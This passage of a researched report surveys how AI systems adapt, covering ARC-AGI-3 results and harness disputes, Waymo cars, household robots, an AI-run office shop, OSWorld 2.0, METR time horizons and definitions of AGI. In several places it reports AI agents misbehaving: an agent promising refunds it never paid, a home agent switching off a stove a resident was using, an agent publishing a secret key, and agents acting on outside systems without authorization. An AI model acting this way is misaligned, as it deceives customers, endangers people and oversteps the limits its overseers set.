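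Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong ideas, much as Gemini did in its search for the tea. Completing a level could also reinforce a mistake. In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. The second level required it to push objects into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the outlines, trying to fill them, and never recovered.

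Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose very quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.78% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 30.16% on 24 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning effort level. The early scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that the foundation had reworded its prompt to invite models to carry information forward, and that retesting six earlier models would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 1.5% to 30%, since the later models shared it.

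Many models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 still did badly here. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Grok 4.6, August | 67.1% | 2.11% |
| Muse Spark Open, October | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 81.7% | 2.55% |

ARC-AGI-2 gives the model its evidence in advance, while ARC-AGI-3 requires it to decide what to try. Training may also have inflated the ARC-AGI-2 scores. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Gemini 3, while reasoning about grids of numbers, once used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation believes that companies' models have been trained, intentionally or not, on so many similar puzzles that they no longer need to adapt much to solve a new one.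 Within weeks, OpenAI raised another possible explanation for GPT-5.6's gap.

### The dispute over the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol could finish Pokémon FireRed but scored only 7.8% on small puzzle games. OpenAI found this odd and attributed the low score to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning the model had done before replying, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

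OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products, one that kept the private reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure comes from the public games and Opus's from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize described the public set as easier in its paper but as harder in its later testing policy, so the comparison doesn't settle which model was better.

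ARC Prize used a plain harness because a single interface makes models easier to compare, and because a more elaborate one can contain its builders' knowledge of the games. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

The foundation also hired researchers to write harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The foundation called this clear evidence that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. But TR87 is not one of the three target games named in the paper, so the harness seems to have helped with one new game and not with another.

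Chollet made a sensible distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He objected to harnesses custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about what the keys do. People who play the games also remember what they were just thinking, so a test that removes this memory from a model is hardly a neutral comparison with them.

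In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning and compacted long conversations. These are the scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
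|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

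In the bottom row of the table, the model did no private reasoning, so the Provider Adapter had none to preserve. The adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so most of that gain must have come from the way it handled the rest of the history. Under the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because without private reasoning it did more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

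Other companies got similar results from Claude. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level, and Strands Agents claims 99.95% with the ordinary software it offers to developers. Tufa Labs won the first round of the foundation's 2026 contest for open-source systems with a small language model that wrote and ran its own Python code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team's handmade tools hurt performance.

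The 62.7% score is therefore more useful for comparing models, while the 99.9% score better shows what a complete system can do. Both are evidence that the system itself adapted as it ran, because nobody explained a rule or added a tool during the games. That makes Astra's result stronger evidence of adaptation than Gemini's first win at Pokémon Blue.

### How Astra worked out the games

ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols. In a game about mechanisms that extend and retract, its notes included the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for the colours of the parts. In another game, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, whether the player was carrying anything, and which screen coordinates worked each control. Claude Opus 5 had already begun to do something similar. According to The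 Decoder, it translated games into algebra and came up with equations for reflections.

Such notes address the failure that ARC Prize had seen in the spring. In cd82, for instance, a model that writes down what the rotation key and the dipping key do can use both rules to plan. The notes are also short, which matters when the harness deletes older material.

Another harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict how patrols would move. A fourth program compared its predictions with the screen. Georgia Tech's WorldCloner had also checked its rules against events, but its designers had specified the form of those rules, whereas Astra wrote its model of each game from scratch. These results are weaker evidence about Astra alone, because it had tools that the human testers lacked.

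With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had thought that a model might solve the games but would need many more experiments than a person. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people or better.

But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it.

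It is harder to tell how new the games were to Astra. The semi-private games were not published, but the 25 public ones show the format, and a company could generate thousands of similar games for training. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from such preparation, but outsiders cannot see what a company has trained a model on. If OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, Astra would already have practised exploring small grid games, though the specific rules would still have been new to it.

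### Near-perfect scores in November

By November 2026 three companies had models with almost perfect scores. ARC Prize's list of results does not label the harnesses, and the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains only that scores there may come from either one. For the models up to September, it is possible to work out which harness lies behind each figure:

| Date, 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
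|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
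| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which must be the Provider Adapter result, since Astra's best Standard score was 62.7%. The October and November scores could come from the same kind of harness, or from models that no longer needed one. The small differences between these scores mean little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

At these scores, the benchmark can barely distinguish between the best models. The games also lack some of the difficulties described in earlier sections. ARC Prize, which says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, points out that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". Players are not told the rules, but each game is a closed environment. In cd82, for example, the same key always has the same effect in the same situation, and there is one definite way to win.

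A new level can introduce a new mechanic. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, the second level lets the player move the mirror line. But the player can see that a new level has begun, and so has an obvious cue to look for changes. The benchmark doesn't include cases where a familiar rule stops working partway through a level. *When Successful Strategies Fail* tested that kind of change in command-line tasks, and the agents' performance dropped substantially.

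ARC Prize aims to release a new benchmark about once a year. In September it said it was considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. In late November its results still covered only the three existing benchmarks.

### The four questions for language models

| System | What changed? | Did the designer foresee the kind of change? | Who or what adapted? | Did it carry over to another task? |
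|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Surroundings and tasks in Minecraft | Yes | The running system, by writing and storing programs | Yes, to new tasks in a new Minecraft world |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Blue | Places, puzzles and opponents | Yes | The model, using its notes; Zhang also improved the harness during the first run | The win does not show this |
| Models in AI GameStore | The whole game | Yes, within short casual games | The model, using a scratchpad, with little success | Only to some of the easier games |
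| GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 | The whole game, with its rules and goal hidden | The format, yes; the particular rules, no | The running system, using its notes and, in one harness, its earlier reasoning | Yes, to new games in the same format |

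## Roads, homes and offices, 2004–2026

In March 2004 DARPA, the US defence agency that later ran SAIL-ON, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself 142 miles across the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the one that went farthest got stuck after about seven miles. When DARPA repeated the race in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

DARPA chose the route, but the desert was not designed for the machines, and neither were the roads, homes and offices where companies have since put AI systems to work. Nobody can list everything that might happen in these places, and people rarely write down everything they expect.

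### From the desert to the city

Stanford University's car Stanley won the 2005 race. DARPA gave each team the route as a list of map coordinates two hours before the start, so Stanley only had to find drivable ground along it. Its lasers detected obstacles about 22 metres ahead, which limited it to about 25 miles an hour. A camera could see further but could not measure whether the ground was flat. Stanley therefore recorded how the ground that its lasers had just found to be flat was coloured in the camera image, and treated similar colours further away as road. It updated the colours as it drove, so it could follow a track from grey gravel onto brown dirt.

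The system adapted while it was running, and nobody had to label the images because the lasers provided the labels. But the designers had foreseen that the road would change colour and had fixed in advance which laser readings counted as flat ground.

In DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, six of the 11 finalists completed about 60 miles on the streets of a closed air base, in traffic that included human drivers. The cars had to obey California traffic law and find another route when a road was blocked, much as Shakey had gone around a blocked door. DARPA supplied a map of the lanes and stop signs, and the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

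In 2009 Google recruited engineers from these teams for a project that became Waymo. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Stopping and asking for help

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, including the streets it can use and factors such as the weather. Waymo maps streets in detail before it opens a service, and its cars do not accept trips outside the mapped area.

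These limits remove many surprises, but a street inside the area can still contain a fallen tree or a parade. Waymo's engineers cannot foresee every situation, so they have given the cars one response that suits many of them. A car that cannot determine how to proceed can slow down or stop and send a question to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way round. The car still steers and brakes itself.

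That response failed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo's cars stopping abruptly at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service.

Dark traffic lights were already familiar to Waymo's cars. According to the company in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the cars treat one as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that the cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the power cut, but that a surge in these requests had caused delays. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*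 (2025) points out the danger of cars losing contact with their remote staff in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo's engineers had prepared the cars for a dark traffic signal, but not for thousands of dark signals at once. Having cars stop and request help works well when only a few need it at a time and someone is free to respond. A power cut makes many cars need help at once, and can also cut their connection to the people who would provide it.

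Three days later, Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update to help its cars handle power cuts. Engineers had diagnosed the problem and chosen the remedy, which the cars received as a new software version. One failure can lead to improvements in every car this way, but such repairs do not always work the first time. Waymo filed a software recall that month because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and the Austin school district had reported further violations after an earlier update.

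### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the differences and percentages, from which these approximate totals follow:

| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |
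| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it lists them so that others can check the results. The human figures come from police reports for the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusted these figures because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others and its cars don't drive equally in all of them.

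It also raised the human figure for injuries to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have had about three-quarters fewer injury crashes. Three serious crashes is a small number to calculate a rate from, but even several more would leave a wide gap.

The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The totals include crashes that were the other driver's fault, some of which even a perfect driver could not have avoided.

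All this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. It is weaker evidence of how well they adapt. A car that stops at a traffic light that has lost power usually doesn't crash, so a power cut could bring the fleet to a halt and barely change the figures in the table.

### How robots learn household tasks

A home gives a robot fewer rules to follow than a road does, and far more things to touch. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and produces movements. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, built one that Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe in detail. They trained it in these steps:

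1. They started with a model that had already learned from images and text on the web. It could recognise a plate before it had ever controlled a robot.
2. They showed it recordings of robots doing tasks correctly. Training raised the probability that the model would produce the recorded movements when it received the same images and instruction.
3. They mixed in recordings from fixed arms and laboratory robots, along with questions about web images. Mobile robots doing household tasks supplied only 2.4% of the examples in this first phase, from about 400 hours in about 100 homes.
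4. In a second phase they concentrated on successful recordings from homes. They added examples in which a person talked a robot through a task step by step, and a component that turns random numbers into smooth movements through ten rounds of refinement.

When someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the model first generates a smaller step, such as "pick up the cup". It then computes the next short movement, checks the camera image again and continues. The model's weights do not change as it works. If someone moves the cup, the robot can follow it because the camera shows the new position, much as Brooks's robot Herbert responded to whatever was in front of it.

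Black and colleagues tested the robots ten times on each task in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, often working for two to five minutes. They did these tasks consistently, but the score was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%.

A second experiment measured how much an unfamiliar home affects performance. The team trained versions of the model on recordings from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms, which suggests that an unfamiliar room was barely a handicap for that version on these tasks.

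### New tasks, new robots and an air fryer

Robots have more difficulty with unfamiliar tasks than with unfamiliar rooms. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from Physical Intelligence that learned from failed attempts as well as good ones. The researchers labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes. When they used the model, they prompted it for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

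Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed clearly more of them than the company's earlier models did. It also did better than those models when an instruction contradicted its training. In the training recordings, rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub, and the researchers told the robot to do the opposite. This resembles give-away checkers, where the goal is reversed, although here a person told the robot about the reversal.

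In another test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. None of the recordings of laundry folding came from these arms, and most came from small, much lighter ones. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the heavy arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the heavy arms better than the tilted grip in the recordings.

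Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and range from 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, and it is hard to be sure which tasks were new. For example, π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person told it each step. The Decoder found that a public dataset used in training shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. The company considers that quite different from its test, but Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether such a large collection of recordings contains something similar to a test task.

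In the air fryer test, a person decided what to do next and the robot worked out how to move. Ai and colleagues then trained a second model on the person's spoken instructions, and the robot could then do the task about as well on its own. It had learned the task without new recordings of movements, but people had supplied the plan and retrained the system.

### How often robots fail in other tests

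*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested several models on four tasks with real robots, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts. Physical Intelligence's original model, π0, succeeded about 72% of the time in the standard setting and about 58% with unfamiliar objects. ACT, which lacked π0's broad training, fell from 48% to 5%. Broad training seems to help a robot cope with new objects, but two other broadly trained models succeeded only about 13% of the time even in the standard setting.

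*HomeLoop* (2026) moved an agent between simulated homes in which a robot works with connected devices. Google's model Gemma attempted 174 combinations of home and task in ten new homes and passed 42.0% of them, compared with 60.3% for the same tasks in the main house. A scripted agent had completed all 174. In the new homes, Gemma also took prohibited actions, which it had never done in the main run. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested one cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was using it.

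Long tasks are especially difficult. The tasks in *PAIR* (2026) were based on requests from survey participants and needed 9.9 steps on average. Six versions of vision-language-action models attempted 120 episodes and completed none. Most attempts failed early because the models could not pick up the object or open the appliance door. The models also struggled with buttons on control panels, and they still failed when given a correct plan.

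Longer tasks are harder to finish because the chances of success at each step multiply, as in Ashby's calculation for parts that must all settle at once. If a robot succeeds at 90% of steps and never recovers from a failure, its chance of finishing ten independent steps is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. To finish 90% of such tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99% of steps. Better recovery would also help, because a robot that can pick up a dropped plate can still finish the task.

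Some warehouse robots already pick and move varied items with more than 99% reliability, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). They can do this because warehouses are more predictable than homes and can be designed around them, as SRI designed Shakey's rooms. At home, a robot has to cope when someone buys new pans or rearranges the furniture. Rivière and Denain found that laundry folding and tidying were closest to practical use. For the other household tasks they reviewed, whether robots could do them in unfamiliar homes was largely untested.

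Robots have begun folding laundry for paying customers, with remote specialists intervening when needed. Physical Intelligence's website includes an account from a partner that folds clothes in laundromats and homes. The partner reports that folding has become faster and better, and that its specialists have to intervene less often.

### Claude runs a shop

Office work can usually be done on a computer, so language models can attempt it. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers by chat. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and shelves.

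By Anthropic's account, Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. After another customer asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a stock of metal cubes and sold many below cost. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

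Claude also gave discounts to Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, Claude agreed and announced that the discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days.

In December 2025 Anthropic described a second trial with newer models, better records of stock and costs, and a procedure that made Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then rarely lost money in a week. The improvement came partly from the models and partly from changes people made after studying the first shop's mistakes. In a separate trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away stock, including a games console, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

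A shopkeeper would know without being told not to give away a console because of a friendly argument. Instructions can just as easily leave out other expectations. Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business, where the instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than earlier models, partly by promising refunds that it did not pay.

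### OSWorld 2.0 and paid remote work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests office work on a larger scale, with 108 tasks on a desktop computer. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old web portal. It must read the policy, match receipts with bank charges and find an employee's details in an earlier report. If the evidence conflicts, it should ask a simulated user.

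Ten of the tasks change while the agent is working. For instance, a new email may arrive during the expenses claim and make part of the earlier work wrong. The agents often missed such messages. They also forgot instructions, guessed instead of asking, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

Each task in the benchmark has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint that the agent's final result meets, while the full-completion score counts a task only if the result meets them all. In the best run, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and a full-completion score of 20.6%.

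Those two numbers describe the same work, so comparing one agent's partial score with another's full-completion score is meaningless. If a company announced a partial score of 50% for a new agent and set it beside Opus's 20.6%, the new agent would appear more than twice as good, although it had done worse than Opus on the same measure. The two scores can even rank agents differently:

| Agent | Partial score | Full completion |
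|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% |

Opus 4.7 finished more tasks than GPT-5.5 but earned slightly less partial credit. Which score matters more depends on the use. A draft that is 90% right may help a person who plans to finish the work, but an expenses claim with the wrong amount may have to be redone.

Even scores of the same type may cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), which describes agents that explore new environments to improve themselves, reports results on an 82-task subset of OSWorld 2.0 from a later release, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on all 108 tasks.

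Agents were much less likely to complete longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison finished any that take more than 163 minutes. Some agents also caused damage that the task score did not measure. One published a secret access key along with the code it had been asked to upload. These results date from June 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they do not establish the limit of what agents can do now.

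*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, applied a stricter standard to paid remote work. It used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Common faults included poor quality, missing parts and files that would not open. The result dates from October 2025, so it is mainly useful as a baseline for later agents.

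### METR's task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured much faster progress. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a three-hour one. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would need, and does not mean that the model works unaided for 12 hours.

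METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

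A later Claude model finished only a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, though their median length was 1.6 hours, far less than METR's 12-hour horizon. The kind of work explains much of the difference. METR's tasks generally state what counts as success, and an agent can run its code to see whether it works. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent often has to discover unstated requirements and may get no sign that it has missed one. METR's horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can run a shop or manage somebody's inbox.

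In 2026, agents from several laboratories also acted on real outside systems without authorization. This is evidence that their competence extends beyond the test setting and that they can fail to stay within its limits.

### Why the results are uneven

The three areas differ in what a mistake costs, how soon anyone notices it and how clearly someone can state the goal:

| Area | Cost of an error | Speed of feedback | Clarity of the goal |
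|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | A person may die, but stopping is often safe | A collision is obvious at once | Fairly high: reach the address safely and legally |
| Homes | Usually a broken or misplaced object, sometimes a fire or injury | A dropped plate is obvious at once; a misplaced one may not be | Depends on what the household wants |
| Offices | Usually money or time, sometimes a leaked secret | Often slow: a bad price may go unnoticed for weeks | Often partly unstated |

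Driving has the strongest record of the three at working without a person in charge, even though its errors are the most serious. The seriousness of those errors led companies to limit where the cars go, employ remote staff and spend years on testing. That effort succeeded because driving has a clear goal and quick feedback, so engineers could tell from millions of miles of driving what had gone wrong. Cars also have a fallback that is usually safe, although the San Francisco power cut showed its limits.

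Unclear goals and slow feedback explain much of the trouble language models have in offices. They do best on software tasks, where the goal is explicit and a test can fail within seconds, and worse when they have to infer what a customer or manager wants. In Claude's shop, a discount pleased the customer immediately, but its cost appeared only in the accounts.

The robots in *PAIR* failed even with correct plans because they could not reliably grasp objects and operate appliances. Homes have unclear goals too, but that cannot be the main reason for these failures. Training data is also harder to get for robots than for self-driving cars, because drivers produce useful recordings on every trip, while people have to collect most robot recordings deliberately.

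### The four questions for roads, homes and offices

| System | What changed? | Did the designer foresee the kind of change? | Who or what adapted? | Did it carry over to another task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | The terrain and the colour of the road | Yes | The running car, by relearning the colours of drivable ground | No |
| Waymo's cars | Traffic, obstacles and a citywide power cut | Single dark signals, yes; thousands at once, no | The cars in ordinary traffic; remote staff and engineers when that was not enough | No; the same task carried over to new cities, with preparation |
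| π0.7 | Rooms, objects, instructions and robot arms | Yes | The robot, using fixed weights; people coached and retrained it for longer new tasks | Yes, to some new tasks, with lower success |
| Claude's shop | Customers' requests, stock and prices | In part | Claude, often briefly; people improved its tools and procedures between trials | The trials did not test this |
| Agents in OSWorld 2.0 | The task, and sometimes new messages during it | Yes, by the benchmark's designers | The running agent, often without success | Yes, across many kinds of computer work, but mostly with partial results |

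## What the record is said to show about artificial general intelligence

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. Meanwhile, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent had fallen behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). People draw opposite conclusions from results like these, partly because they mean different things by AGI.

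According to Huxiu, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 article on military technology that hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities, because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover spam filters and chess programs. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested AGI. Adopting the name did not settle how to tell when someone had achieved it.

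### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave a definition that could apply to any agent: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They pointed out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Their earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes intelligence as dealing with possibilities "which cannot be wholly anticipated".

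Their formula turns this into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, including its rules and whatever it rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
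- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a program can describe.
- Υ is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose only two environments exist. One is ordinary checkers, with a three-bit description. In the other, capturing becomes optional halfway through the evening, which takes four bits to describe. Real descriptions would be far longer, but the arithmetic would work the same way. If a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, V is the agent's chance of winning:

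| Agent | Ordinary checkers (weight 1/8) | Changed checkers (weight 1/16) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.119 |
| Adaptable player | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.131 |

The adaptable player gets the higher total although it is worse at ordinary checkers. But if the changed game took six bits to describe, its weight would fall to 1/64, and the specialist would have the higher total, 0.114 to 0.098. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that simpler environments count for more. An agent that copes only with complicated surprises therefore gains little.

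Legg and Hutter also considered how fast an agent should learn. An agent may solve a hard problem immediately only because it has experience, or eventually only because it searched for a very long time. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

This definition requires more adaptation than any other, since its environments include ones whose rules change without warning. But nobody can use it directly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program and there are infinitely many environments to test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents.

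### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguished having a skill from being able to acquire one. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere, whereas a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Chollet concluded that no single skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless that skill is learning new skills across a broad range of tasks.

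He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. The first is the more efficient learner, unless its programmer had built in a strategy for that game.

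Chollet also distinguished three degrees of generalization:

- Local generalization covers new examples of a known kind, such as cat photographs that a trained classifier has not seen.
- Broad generalization covers situations that the developers could not foresee within one area, such as driving or housework.
- Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks across an unknown range of areas.

In 2019 François Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad level of generalization. He also wanted test tasks to be new to the developers as well as the system, because a developer who knows the tasks can build in the answers.

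*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's comparison of children and adults shows why this doubt is reasonable, since a child may learn faster than an adult but still make mistakes the adult would avoid.

Astra used few moves in new games, which is impressive by Chollet's standard. But how well it did by that standard also depends on how much it had practised similar games in training, and only OpenAI knows that.

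### Human breadth and paid work

Other definitions compare AI systems with people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework grades a system's breadth separately from how well it performs, so a system could be broad but mediocre.

Economic definitions are based on work instead. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the definition in OpenAI's charter into two requirements: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, proposed in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid for.

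These four approaches demand very different amounts of adaptation:

| Definition | What the machine must do | How much it must adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals across all computable environments | Enough to learn in each one, including those that change |
| Chollet | Acquire new skills efficiently | Adaptation is the thing being measured |
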